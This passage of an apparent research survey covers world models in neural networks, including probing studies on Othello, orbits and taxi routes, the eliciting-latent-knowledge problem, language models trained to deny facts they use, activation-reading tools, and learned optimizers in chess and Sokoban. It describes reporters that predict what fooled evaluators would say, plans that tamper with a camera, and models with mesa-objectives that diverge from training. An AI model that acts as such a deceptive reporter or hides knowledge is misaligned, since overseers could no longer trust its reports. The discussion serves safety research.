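Strengthening the correct position after every turn raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with detours from 63% to 72%. This supports the explanation, though many failures remained. It doesn't show that the network trained on shortest routes had a coherent map. Only 12.7% of that network's intersections reached 90% accuracy, and a probe could recover only 23.5% of its streets. The behavioural tests correctly identified which network had the better map, but the random-walk network's middling score didn't mean its map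 was incoherent.

Training can also encourage a network to represent different routes to the same place similarly. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that when networks were trained to predict more steps ahead, their internal states became more similar for different paths to the same position with the same goal. In the taxi setting, training a small network to predict its own next internal state raised the share of streets a probe could recover, from 81.9% to 94.8%, but success with detours hardly changed, rising from 77.5% to 78.5%.

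### What does a network treat as the same?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how networks learn. A learner given a few examples has to guess about other cases, and its guesses show which cases it treats as alike.

Suppose a researcher labels every Othello board 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. The researcher then fine-tunes a network (continues its training on a small new dataset) using 100 transcripts, each with the label of the board it leads to. The labels have no pattern, except that transcripts leading to the same board have the same label. A network that generalizes by board should therefore give the same answer for transcripts that lead to the same board, including transcripts that weren't in the dataset.

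Let $m_D(x)$ be the answer for transcript $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\varphi(x)$ the board that $x$ leads to. The two scores are

$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) = \varphi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) \neq \varphi(x')\big)$$

averaged over 100 datasets and rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. A network that always answers 1 would respect the state perfectly but never distinguish two states.

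On the row of five squares, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, a transformer whose top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict Othello moves therefore left the network about as likely to give the same answer for the same board, but made it more likely to give the same answer for different boards.

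Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network was grouping boards with the same legal moves, so they split the score for distinguishing state into two cases. The score was 0.46 for different boards that share their legal moves and 0.63 for boards that don't. They also fine-tuned a network to output the board itself. It often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. On the row of squares, this grouping would merge squares 2, 3 and 4.

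This result is compatible with the probes that recovered nearly every square of the board. A network's activations can contain the board along with other facts, such as the order of the moves, and fine-tuning can use any of them. To respect the state, the network's predictions must depend only on the board, whereas a probe can find the board even when other facts are present. The random labels are also a hard case, because knowing the label of one board doesn't help predict the label of a similar one. On the simpler question of whether there were more black or white discs, the transformer trained on Othello reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights, so its training had left it with something useful about the board.

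### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the same work, Vafa and his co-authors trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the sun and up to ten planets, sampled at regular intervals, and predicted the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

Johannes Kepler could predict orbits by treating them as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

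$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and the planet, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. To find out whether the network's generalizations followed Newton's law, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

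They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and summarized its predictions using symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which does not include distance. When a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression on its predictions produced Newton's formula every time.

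The strange formulas aren't necessarily laws that the network holds, because symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even when no short formula describes the predictions well. The comparison is also a little unfair, because no network could work out the force from the orbit alone without knowing the planet's mass, $m_2$. A planet's acceleration is the force divided by its own mass, or $Gm_1/r^2$, so a light planet and a heavier one follow the same orbit as long as the sun is far heavier than both.

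The researchers partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal the masses. Its predictions gave $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which correctly weakens with distance but is still wrong. For our solar system, they had rescaled the forces so that the planets' masses didn't matter. The network therefore does seem to have failed to learn how force depends on distance.

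Even language models trained on a great deal of text about physics can fail this kind of test. Vafa and his co-authors gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor.

### A transformer that does represent the force

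In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the training setup. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn from data which positions were close together. A linear probe on its tokens recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. They argued that such an inaccurate representation of position made the law very hard to learn, because the force depends on distance.

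The researchers gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training to keep small errors from building up. The networks predicted orbits well, but a probe for the force still reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.9. It rose to about 0.999 when the researchers limited the network's input to the last two positions.

The equation of motion explains why. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

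$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A network that sees only two positions can hardly predict well without computing something equivalent to that last term.

From the network given 100 positions, probes instead recovered the size and orientation of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the network given two. The network given 100 also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the usual training for accurate prediction favoured Kepler's description over Newton's.

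Liu and colleagues dismiss the network with the longer history as a curve-fitter. That seems too harsh, because the ellipse is a compact and correct description of every orbit in the data. The network lacks Newton's law, but it has a world model in the sense that it represents the state. If a second star were added, Newton's rule would need only another force, whereas the planet's path would no longer be an ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect a network with the law to do better in such unfamiliar cases, but this is speculation, since their evidence for the two models comes from linear probes.

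They also gave the network part of the answer by choosing two positions, which they knew Newton's law requires. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so the network couldn't learn how the force depends on mass. Their result shows that a transformer can represent the force if the training setup encourages it. They didn't fine-tune their network on new tasks, so we don't know whether it would pass the test that the original network failed.

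### Failing, passing and probing

If a network fails one of these tests, the tested rule doesn't reliably govern how it generalizes. The network could have no model, a coarser one that groups boards by their legal moves, or a different one, such as the ellipse. The random-walk network had a good map but sometimes failed to track its position on it. The test scores alone couldn't distinguish these cases.

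Fine-tuning complicates the question because it changes the network. Park's network had a map of the world's cities, but after fine-tuning on distances it failed to put new cities on that map. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10 to 500, the Othello transformer's score for respecting state fell from 0.86 to 0.58, while its score for distinguishing state rose from 0.36 to 0.85. So the scores depend on both the network and how it is trained.

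Passing these tests shows that, in the situations tested, a network behaves as if it had learned the rule. The Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 on the compression test and at least 0.99 on both parts of the distinction test. When researchers replaced up to half of its moves, at least 96% of its games remained legal. But Lin and colleagues found a large collection of local heuristics in this kind of network, and those may be enough to pass.

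Unlike detours and fine-tuning, a probe can find a map that a network uses unreliably, but it can also score well on a network that will fail when its task changes. A probe located the taxi 91% of the time in the network that produced almost no valid routes once a tenth of its turns had been changed. Detours and fine-tuning are therefore better evidence than a probe for somebody who wants to use a network on a new task. Even Li and colleagues, who define a world model by a network's internals, say that the crucial question is often whether good performance will generalize beyond the test data.

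Researchers can also apply the idea behind compression and distinction inside a network. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compared which neurons different prompts activated in transformers that wrote out their intermediate steps. Two prompts activated nearly the same neurons if they led to the same state, and nearly separate ones if they didn't. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the neurons responded to little besides the state. Finding out whether the network works out each state by one rule or by many would still require an intervention like the one on the taxi's position.

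## Why does the ambiguity matter for eliciting latent knowledge?

The researchers who probed the taxi network already knew where the taxi was. Reading a network would be more useful if it revealed facts that people couldn't find out any other way. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, turned this into a research problem. The problem, usually called ELK, is how to train a network to report what it knows. But "what it knows" may mean something different for a network with a world model than for one that has only learned to infer.

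### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault, which contains a diamond, a camera and so many automatic defences that no person can operate them all. A *predictor* network takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

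Some action sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" It can use everything the predictor has computed. People can train the reporter only on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and they hope it will also answer correctly in the others.

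Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* reads the diamond's location from the predictor's internal variables and states it in human terms. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would give after watching the predicted video.

Suppose a thief comes every night. A plan can lock the door, put a convincing picture of the diamond in front of the camera, do both, or do neither. The thief steals the diamond unless the door is locked.

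| Plan | Is the diamond there? (direct translator) | Does it look as if it is? (human simulator) |
|---|---|---|
| Do neither | No | No |
| Lock the door | Yes | Yes |
| Lock the door and put up the picture | Yes | Yes |
| Put up the picture | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only on the last plan, which people who see only the video can't label correctly. If they leave it out of the training data, both reporters score perfectly. If they include it and label it "yes", the human simulator scores better.

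### Can better training data separate them?

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to improve the training data. In one, a person would operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video truthfully. An observer might not think of the operator's trick, so a reporter that copied the observer would make mistakes. But a reporter could also copy a person who systematically checks for every trick that people know. That reporter would pass this training, then fail when the search program found a trick based on physics that people don't understand.

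Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider training methods that give feedback on an agent's answers and do not favour one agent over another when both are equally capable in training. If the feedback is always correct in training but would be wrong in some other situation, such a method may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's judgement instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent does this.

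The first result shows only that training may go wrong, not that it usually does. It also doesn't cover methods that choose between agents by looking inside them, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback.

### What the Bayesian network adds

To describe what a translator would do, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor does inference in a Bayesian network, the kind of generative model for which Cooper proved that exact inference is hard. The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the first part of the video, computes the joint probabilities of all the other variables, and outputs the probabilities for the rest of the video. If it predicts an image of a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in the joint probabilities.

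If the predictor has a world model, the direct translator has something to translate. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator can go through the points, find the diamond and pick the matching description. The human simulator instead takes only the actions and the predicted video, and does inference in the Bayesian network that people use.

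Christiano and colleagues write that any trained model will reason in a "messy and complicated way", perhaps with simple heuristics and different models for different situations. They still use the Bayesian network as a simple test case, because a method meant to work whatever the network has learned must also work if it has learned a Bayesian network. They also think a realistic predictor would probably do something similar for part of its reasoning.

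Some of the proposed remedies depend on this assumption, such as penalizing a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor has to compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute the video, so the direct translator can use earlier variables than the human simulator can.

There is a counterexample even with the Bayesian network in place. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter that answers as soon as it can determine either what people will believe or whether the diamond is safe can answer sooner than the direct translator, and it would say the diamond is safe even if the robber later steals it.

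### What if there is no variable for the diamond?

If the predictor amortizes, it may go from plans to images without working out what happens to the diamond. Let $l$ be 1 if the plan locks the door and $s$ be 1 if it puts up the picture. At least three networks predict the image perfectly:

| How the network predicts the image | What a reporter could read |
|---|---|
| It computes whether the diamond survives, $d$, and predicts a diamond if $d$ or $s$ is 1 | $d$ |
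| It has a separate unit for each of the three plans that lead to an image of a diamond, and adds them up | The sum of the two units for plans that lock the door |
| It computes $n = l + s$ and predicts a diamond if $n$ is at least 1 | Nothing that separates the locked door from the picture |

The network with $d$ fits the world-model reading. If a reporter trained on plans without the picture learns to read $d$, it will be right about all four plans, but it could still learn to read the predicted image instead.

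The network with separate units is a list, like the night watchman's. Its reporter would need a weight of 1 on the units for "lock the door" and "do both", and 0 on the unit for "put up the picture". Training on plans without the picture determines only the first of these weights, because the other two units are never active. A correct weighted sum exists, but what the reporter learns from easy plans doesn't carry over to hard ones. With a thousand plans that people can't label, training would leave a thousand weights undetermined.

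In the network that computes $n$, locking the door and putting up the picture produce identical activations, so a reporter that reads only these activations can't tell whether the diamond is there. A reporter could instead work out the answer from $l$ in the plan, but then it would have to reason about thieves itself, and people would have to train it to do that correctly.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor must in some sense know about tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict the images from a camera that no longer shows the room. The network with $n$ is an artificial counterexample. Their argument is stronger when tampering has later effects. If a guard takes the picture down every morning, the morning's image depends on whether the diamond is really there, and a network that predicts it must treat the two plans differently somewhere. But if the picture stays up forever,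 the network never has to distinguish the plans to predict the video, just as it never has to track the colours on a full board to predict Othello moves.

### Does "what the network knows" still mean anything?

Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list signs that together would strongly suggest it. For example, some feature of the network's computation should be reliably correlated with the fact, and this correlation should partly explain why the network predicts well. The network's prediction in the given case should also be better than it would be if the fact were otherwise. The network with $n$ lacks this last sign when the picture is up, because its prediction would be equally good whether or not the diamond was there. So the criteria give no reason to say it knows the diamond is gone.

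However, the criteria don't require a separate world model. If the guard comes every morning, a network with a list of plans could meet them all, because its prediction for the morning would be right only if the diamond was really gone.

One could also define the network's knowledge by its predictions about inspections. To find out whether it knows the diamond is there, we could add "take down anything in front of the camera" to the plan and see whether the predicted image still shows a diamond. This would work for any accurate predictor, whatever is inside it. But a good fake diamond would pass the inspection, and an amortized predictor may predict poorly the results of inspections that were rare in its training. Christiano and colleagues also don't want safety to depend on adding more and more sensors while an AI system searches for plans that fool the sensors.

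Friedl and colleagues assume a definite answer. In their definition, an agent has a subjective model $\mathcal{M}^A$ of its environment, and its answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is honest if, for every other possible value $\hat{y}$,

$$P_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \ge P_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations})$$

They assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment, and they ask what an honest answer would be if it didn't. The network with $n$ is a simple case of this problem. Its predictions fit both models with a variable for the diamond and models without one, so its honest answer depends on which model we attribute to it.

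The network's knowledge is therefore well defined for the images it predicts and for any hidden fact that has its own variable. For other hidden facts, whether the network has the knowledge depends on how much work a reporter may do before we say that the reporter worked out the answer itself.

### Knowledge as correlation with the truth

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski proposed a definition of knowledge that doesn't refer to internal variables. He started from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account, in which somebody knows a fact if it is true, they believe it, they wouldn't believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. Demski interpreted "would" using conditional probability. Suppose a predictor has seen somebody push the first domino in a row and expects the last one to fall. If we held the last domino up by hand, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so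 on a causal interpretation of "would" it wouldn't know that the domino was going to fall. On Demski's interpretation it does know, because in ordinary cases its expectation correlates with what happens.

The last two conditions then amount to a correlation between the fact and the belief. For ELK, Demski thinks we can trust a reporter if and only if its saying X is highly correlated with X being true. This criterion works for either reading, since a list of plans can correlate with the truth as well as a world model can.

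But a correlation depends on which situations come up, and Demski warns that it could be high in training and low once people use the system. Suppose half of all plans lock the door and, independently, 1% put up the picture. The human simulator is then wrong only when the picture is up and the door is unlocked, which is 0.5% of the time. If putting up a picture is easier than locking the door, a search for the easiest plan that shows a diamond will find one that puts up the picture and leaves the door unlocked, so the human simulator will always be wrong.

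Treating correlation as knowledge can also credit a network with knowing too much. An encrypted message is perfectly correlated with its contents, but a network that only copies the message hasn't worked out the contents. Demski's more detailed proposal uses a large probability distribution that covers the predictor's computation, the outside world and events that people can describe. The reporter's answer is the probability of such an event given everything the predictor computed. Demski recognizes that if the distribution includes all the logical consequences of the computation, the reporter will give answers that the predictor never worked out, and that it isn't clear how to include only the consequences it did work out. The distribution must also already cover the unfamiliar concepts that the predictor might use, so part of the translation has to be done in advance.

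### Settling for less

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to what they call narrow elicitation. The reporter only has to answer questions that people already understand, in cases where the answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what had happened. It doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts.

Christiano and colleagues want to know, above all, whether things look normal for the normal reason. When a chair looks the same as it did a minute ago, the usual reason is that nobody has touched it. If somebody has replaced it with a carefully chosen copy, the reporter must not say that the original chair has been there all along. It doesn't have to explain the replacement, and may even say that the chair looks the same by chance. They think there is a good chance that such answers would be enough to use powerful AI safely, since people who stay safe can work out harder questions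 later.

A monitor may be able to detect that a prediction has an unusual cause even if the network has no variable for the diamond. In the network with separate units, a plan that puts up the picture activates a unit that was never active in the cases people checked, so a monitor could raise an alarm without anybody knowing what the unit stands for. It would also raise an alarm for "lock the door and put up the picture", which leaves the diamond safe, and for every other unfamiliar plan. In the network with $n$, putting up the picture alone would never raise an alarm, because it produces the same activations as locking the door.

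### Training the world model separately

Another response is to build a system with a world model by design, keeping it separate from an amortized inference machine, as Bengio and Hu proposed. The world model could be a network that scores how well a proposed answer fits a question. The inference machine would learn to propose answers that get good scores. It could train on unlimited questions generated by the system, so it could be very large without overfitting the limited real data. The system would need real data only for the world model, which should represent causes and its own uncertainty.

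In the SmartVault, the inference machine would generate complete stories, such as "the thief took the diamond and left a picture", and the world model would score them. Researchers would know where to look for the world model, as they do for the decoder in a variational autoencoder.

But the inference machine can still give wrong answers. Suppose only two stories fit a video that shows the diamond. The world model assigns a joint probability of 0.01 to the story in which the diamond is safe and 0.03 to the one with the picture, so the diamond is gone with probability 0.75. If the inference machine produces only the first story, the system will assign probability 1 to the diamond being safe, even though its world model would have assigned the right probability to the other story if the inference machine had produced it. This kind of mistake is most likely with rare tricks.

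Even a separate world model would also have to be translated, because we wouldn't automatically know what its variables mean. Christiano and colleagues assumed a separate world model from the beginning, since their predictor does inference in a Bayesian network, and they still couldn't rule out the human simulator.

### Variables with names

Bengio's later designs try to avoid translation by giving every variable a name in ordinary language. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish verified facts from things that people have said. If a guard writes that the diamond is safe, the data contain the statement "the guard wrote that the diamond is safe", and "the diamond is safe" becomes a hidden variable that might explain it. People can then ask whether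 the diamond is safe rather than what a guard would write.

Bengio says this doesn't fully solve ELK. He claims only that, in the limit of unlimited data and computation, the system will be right whenever it is confident that a statement is true or false. It may still fail to report something it could have worked out. People would carry out a risky plan only if the system were confident that the probability of harm was below some limit.

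*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. A Predictor estimates probabilities, either directly or by averaging over explanations suggested by an Explainer, which is an amortized network. When someone has made a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true among the possible explanations. The Predictor judges every statement in an explanation, and training penalizes inconsistent probabilities.

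This design separates suggesting explanations from judging them, which is not the separation that Bengio and Hu proposed. The Predictor learns to output posterior probabilities, so it is itself a kind of recognition network, and the design doesn't require it to store the rules of the world separately.

The names help only if they keep their meaning where nobody can check. "The diamond is in the room" could come to mean "a careful person would conclude that the diamond is in the room", and both meanings might fit all the verified examples. When asked, Bengio admitted that he couldn't completely rule out this drift, and suggested testing for it by comparing the system with an ordinary language model. The comparison could detect a strange use of words, but an ordinary language model may itself answer with what people would say. To keep meanings stable, Bengio and colleagues rely on language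 building new statements from familiar parts, and on requiring statements to be consistent. Christiano and colleagues had also considered consistency checks, and suspected that a bad reporter could always find a consistent false story, although they thought their argument was far from conclusive.

Bengio and colleagues also concede that the Predictor may have internal representations that no statement expresses. They argue that their safety guarantees don't require a full solution to ELK.

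### Reading hidden knowledge from language models

Recent experiments test whether researchers can elicit knowledge that a language model doesn't state. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model, for example, replied as if the user were female but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model then tried to guess the secret with the help of various techniques. The techniques that worked best overall involved writing the beginning of a reply and letting the trained model continue it, without looking inside the model.

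This experiment doesn't presuppose a world model, because it requires only that the fact influence what the model writes, which can also happen with a learned mapping. People already know the concept and the model can put the fact into words, so nothing needs translating. The only difficulty is getting around the model's training to deny the fact.

Other methods do look inside the model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Such an oracle is a reporter in the ELK sense. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles can recover facts that researchers trained into the other model, even when the facts don't appear in the text that model is reading. The paper is about oracles that fail on particular concepts after further training.

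However, a tool of this kind can answer correctly without reporting what the other model knows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3, the better method was right 64% of the time on average, and the same language model did equally well when given only the original text, without activations. With Ministral, the text alone did better, at 68% compared with 61%.

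They also trained a network to reconstruct the text from the activations. A language model that saw only this reconstruction did about as well as the better method on most kinds of question. In another test, the model that put the activations into words knew facts that the model under study didn't, and it often answered from its own knowledge. A reporter would be doing the same if it recovered the SmartVault's plan from the activations and worked out the diamond's fate by itself. Even if its answer were right, it wouldn't show what the predictor knew.

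Natural language autoencoders use a stricter check. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains most of the information in the activation, but not that everything in the description is true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training doesn't make these less frequent. Even a perfect description can't supply information that the activation lacks. For the network with $n$, the description "one measure taken" would allow a perfect reconstruction without mentioning the diamond.

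*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of a model's activations on an English essay reveal which of nine native languages the writer has. The researchers also asked the model directly, using 32 different wordings, to check that this knowledge is latent. A recognition network could learn to infer native language from word choice without any model of how people learn English, so success on this test is consistent with either a world model or learned inference alone.

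*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) states the assumption behind much of this work, that a model has internal features that track the truth even when its outputs are adapted to what an evaluator can see. The method trains a language model with evaluators of varying quality, tells it which quality applies, and then asks for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. The assumption concerns features that represent states, not rules for how states change. It could hold for a list whose entries feed into a shared feature for the diamond, but it fails for a list whose entries lead straight to images and for the network with $n$. Even if the assumption holds, the model might learn to imitate a very good evaluator who can still be fooled.

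In the experiments with secrets and native languages, the researchers could score the results because they knew the answers. To test the problem that Christiano and colleagues described, they could simulate a vault in which they know where the diamond is but someone watching the video can't always tell. They would train the reporter only on plans that the observer can judge correctly, then score it on the others. If it failed, they could check whether plans that save the diamond and plans that only appear to save it produce different activations in the predictor. If so, a better reporter might be possible; otherwise, the predictor itself would need different training.

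## Why does the ambiguity matter for detecting learned optimization?

In the SmartVault, a search program tries many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best. People know this program optimizes because they wrote it. But training might also produce a network that searches among options by some criterion, without anyone designing it to. Such a network, called a *learned optimizer*, could be very good at achieving something its developers didn't want, so safety researchers want to be able to detect one.

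### An optimizer by its internal structure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The paper calls a trained network of this kind a *mesa-optimizer* and the network's objective the *mesa-objective*. The *base objective* is the one that training used to select the network.

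The objective a network learns can differ from the one it was trained on. For example, if training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red, the agent might learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things. It would earn the same rewards in training either way.

A system can achieve something without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, and its designer did the optimizing. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors say that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called this a "very mechanistic" definition. He mentioned another approach, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which it makes sense to attribute goals to a system if doing so helps to predict it.

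The mechanistic definition leads to the same difficulty as the term "world model", because different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. Suppose two players take turns to remove one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of four. At least three programs play perfectly with piles of up to 20 counters:

- The search program tries every sequence of moves to the end of the game and picks a move that guarantees a win.
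- The table lists the right move for each of the 20 piles. Somebody made it by running the search program.
- The formula divides the pile by four and removes the remainder.

If no move guarantees a win, each program takes one counter, so all three always make the same moves. Only the search program is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. A trained network could resemble any of the three, or a mixture of them.

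In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) instead judged planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to emulate a planner almost perfectly. By their criteria, an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think.

### Direct and amortized optimization

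The table in the counter game stores the results of earlier searches. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Conjecture at the time, called this kind of thing amortized optimization in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* and contrasted it with direct optimization. If $U(x,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $x$, a direct optimizer computes

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a U(x,a)$$

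afresh in every situation. Amortized optimization, like amortized inference, instead trains a network $f_\theta$ in advance to give the solutions, by minimizing its average error $\ell$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, a^*(x)\big)\big]$$

Millidge counts nearly all of today's machine learning as amortized, including model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent has no explicit model of its environment.

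Millidge thinks the two kinds of optimizer differ in safety. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in completely new ways. It also needs very little data. A chess program that searches needs only the rules, while an amortized one has to learn from millions of games. An amortized optimizer can go only as far beyond its training data as its network generalizes, so he expects its behaviour to stay close to what it learned. If dangerous behaviour is improbable given the data, more computation should make an amortized optimizer safer, because its network will match the data better. People have to get the reward function right to make either kind safe, and for an amortized optimizer they also have to choose the right data.

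These claims depend on safe data and on the network generalizing as expected. Millidge recognizes that the network might not generalize this way, but suggests that people could characterize an amortized system's unfamiliar behaviour precisely before using it. That seems too optimistic, because the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity tested rarely made illegal moves in ordinary games but lost most of their games to an adversary.

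Another objection is that direct and amortized optimization are two ends of a range. The chess engine Leela combines a network, which suggests moves and scores positions, with a program that explores those suggestions. If the program can examine only one position, the engine plays the network's first choice. With a larger budget it searches more, but no particular budget turns it into a direct optimizer. Millidge describes such hybrids and expects advanced AI to be one that is mostly amortized. He also allows that a network trained to amortize might learn to do direct optimization internally, if that is the best way to get the right answers. Someone who knows how a network was trained would therefore still have to look inside it to tell whether it does direct optimization.

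### Looking ahead in chess

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, suggested that a plain network could plausibly play chess well only by learning something like a tree search. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks that do play well, but we can't tell from their strength alone whether they look ahead.

Jenner and colleagues therefore examined the internal workings of Leela's network, without its search program. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

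The network has separate activations for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could test whether it uses information about h4 when it chooses the knight move. They made a small change to the position that affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the network on the original position and replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed position. In a middle layer, doing this for the square of the player's second move, such as h4, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the changed square and the first move's destination, the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

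The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares different lines of play, which is what they would call search. It might instead recognize a familiar pattern of sacrifice and checkmate and recall the whole line, so their evidence is consistent with both search and stored results. The training method doesn't settle the question either. The network was trained by amortized optimization, learning to imitate the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network, but it could have learned to do some searching of its own to reproduce those results.

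*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same network considers several lines of play and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looked ahead depended heavily on the position. Considering alternatives is closer to search, but to count as search, the network would also have to choose among them by some score.

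There is evidence that it doesn't always do so. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each layer into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these puzzles, look-ahead worked much as before. Most solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers changed the network's activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

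Leela's network also estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97% of these puzzles, its estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move it chose. A program that looked one move ahead and compared those two estimates would have preferred the correct move. The network therefore has look-ahead and something like an objective, but its output doesn't reliably follow either. Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't specify how much of a system's output a search must control for the system to count as an optimizer.

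Sandmann and colleagues also ran the kind of search that had produced the network's training data. That search gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average, so the network was failing to match the search it had learned to imitate. These positions had probably never occurred in training. Amortized optimization should produce this sort of mistake, because caution that is sensible in ordinary games carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

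### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play it by model-free reinforcement learning. The network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set and did better when it had extra time before its first move.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network of the same design and looked for a plan inside it (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). A probe predicted which way boxes would move up to 50 steps later with over 90% accuracy. Changing the activations according to the probe could redirect a box to at least one alternative direction in 82.5% of cases. Six extra steps of thinking time raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the represented plan became longer and more accurate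 during those steps.

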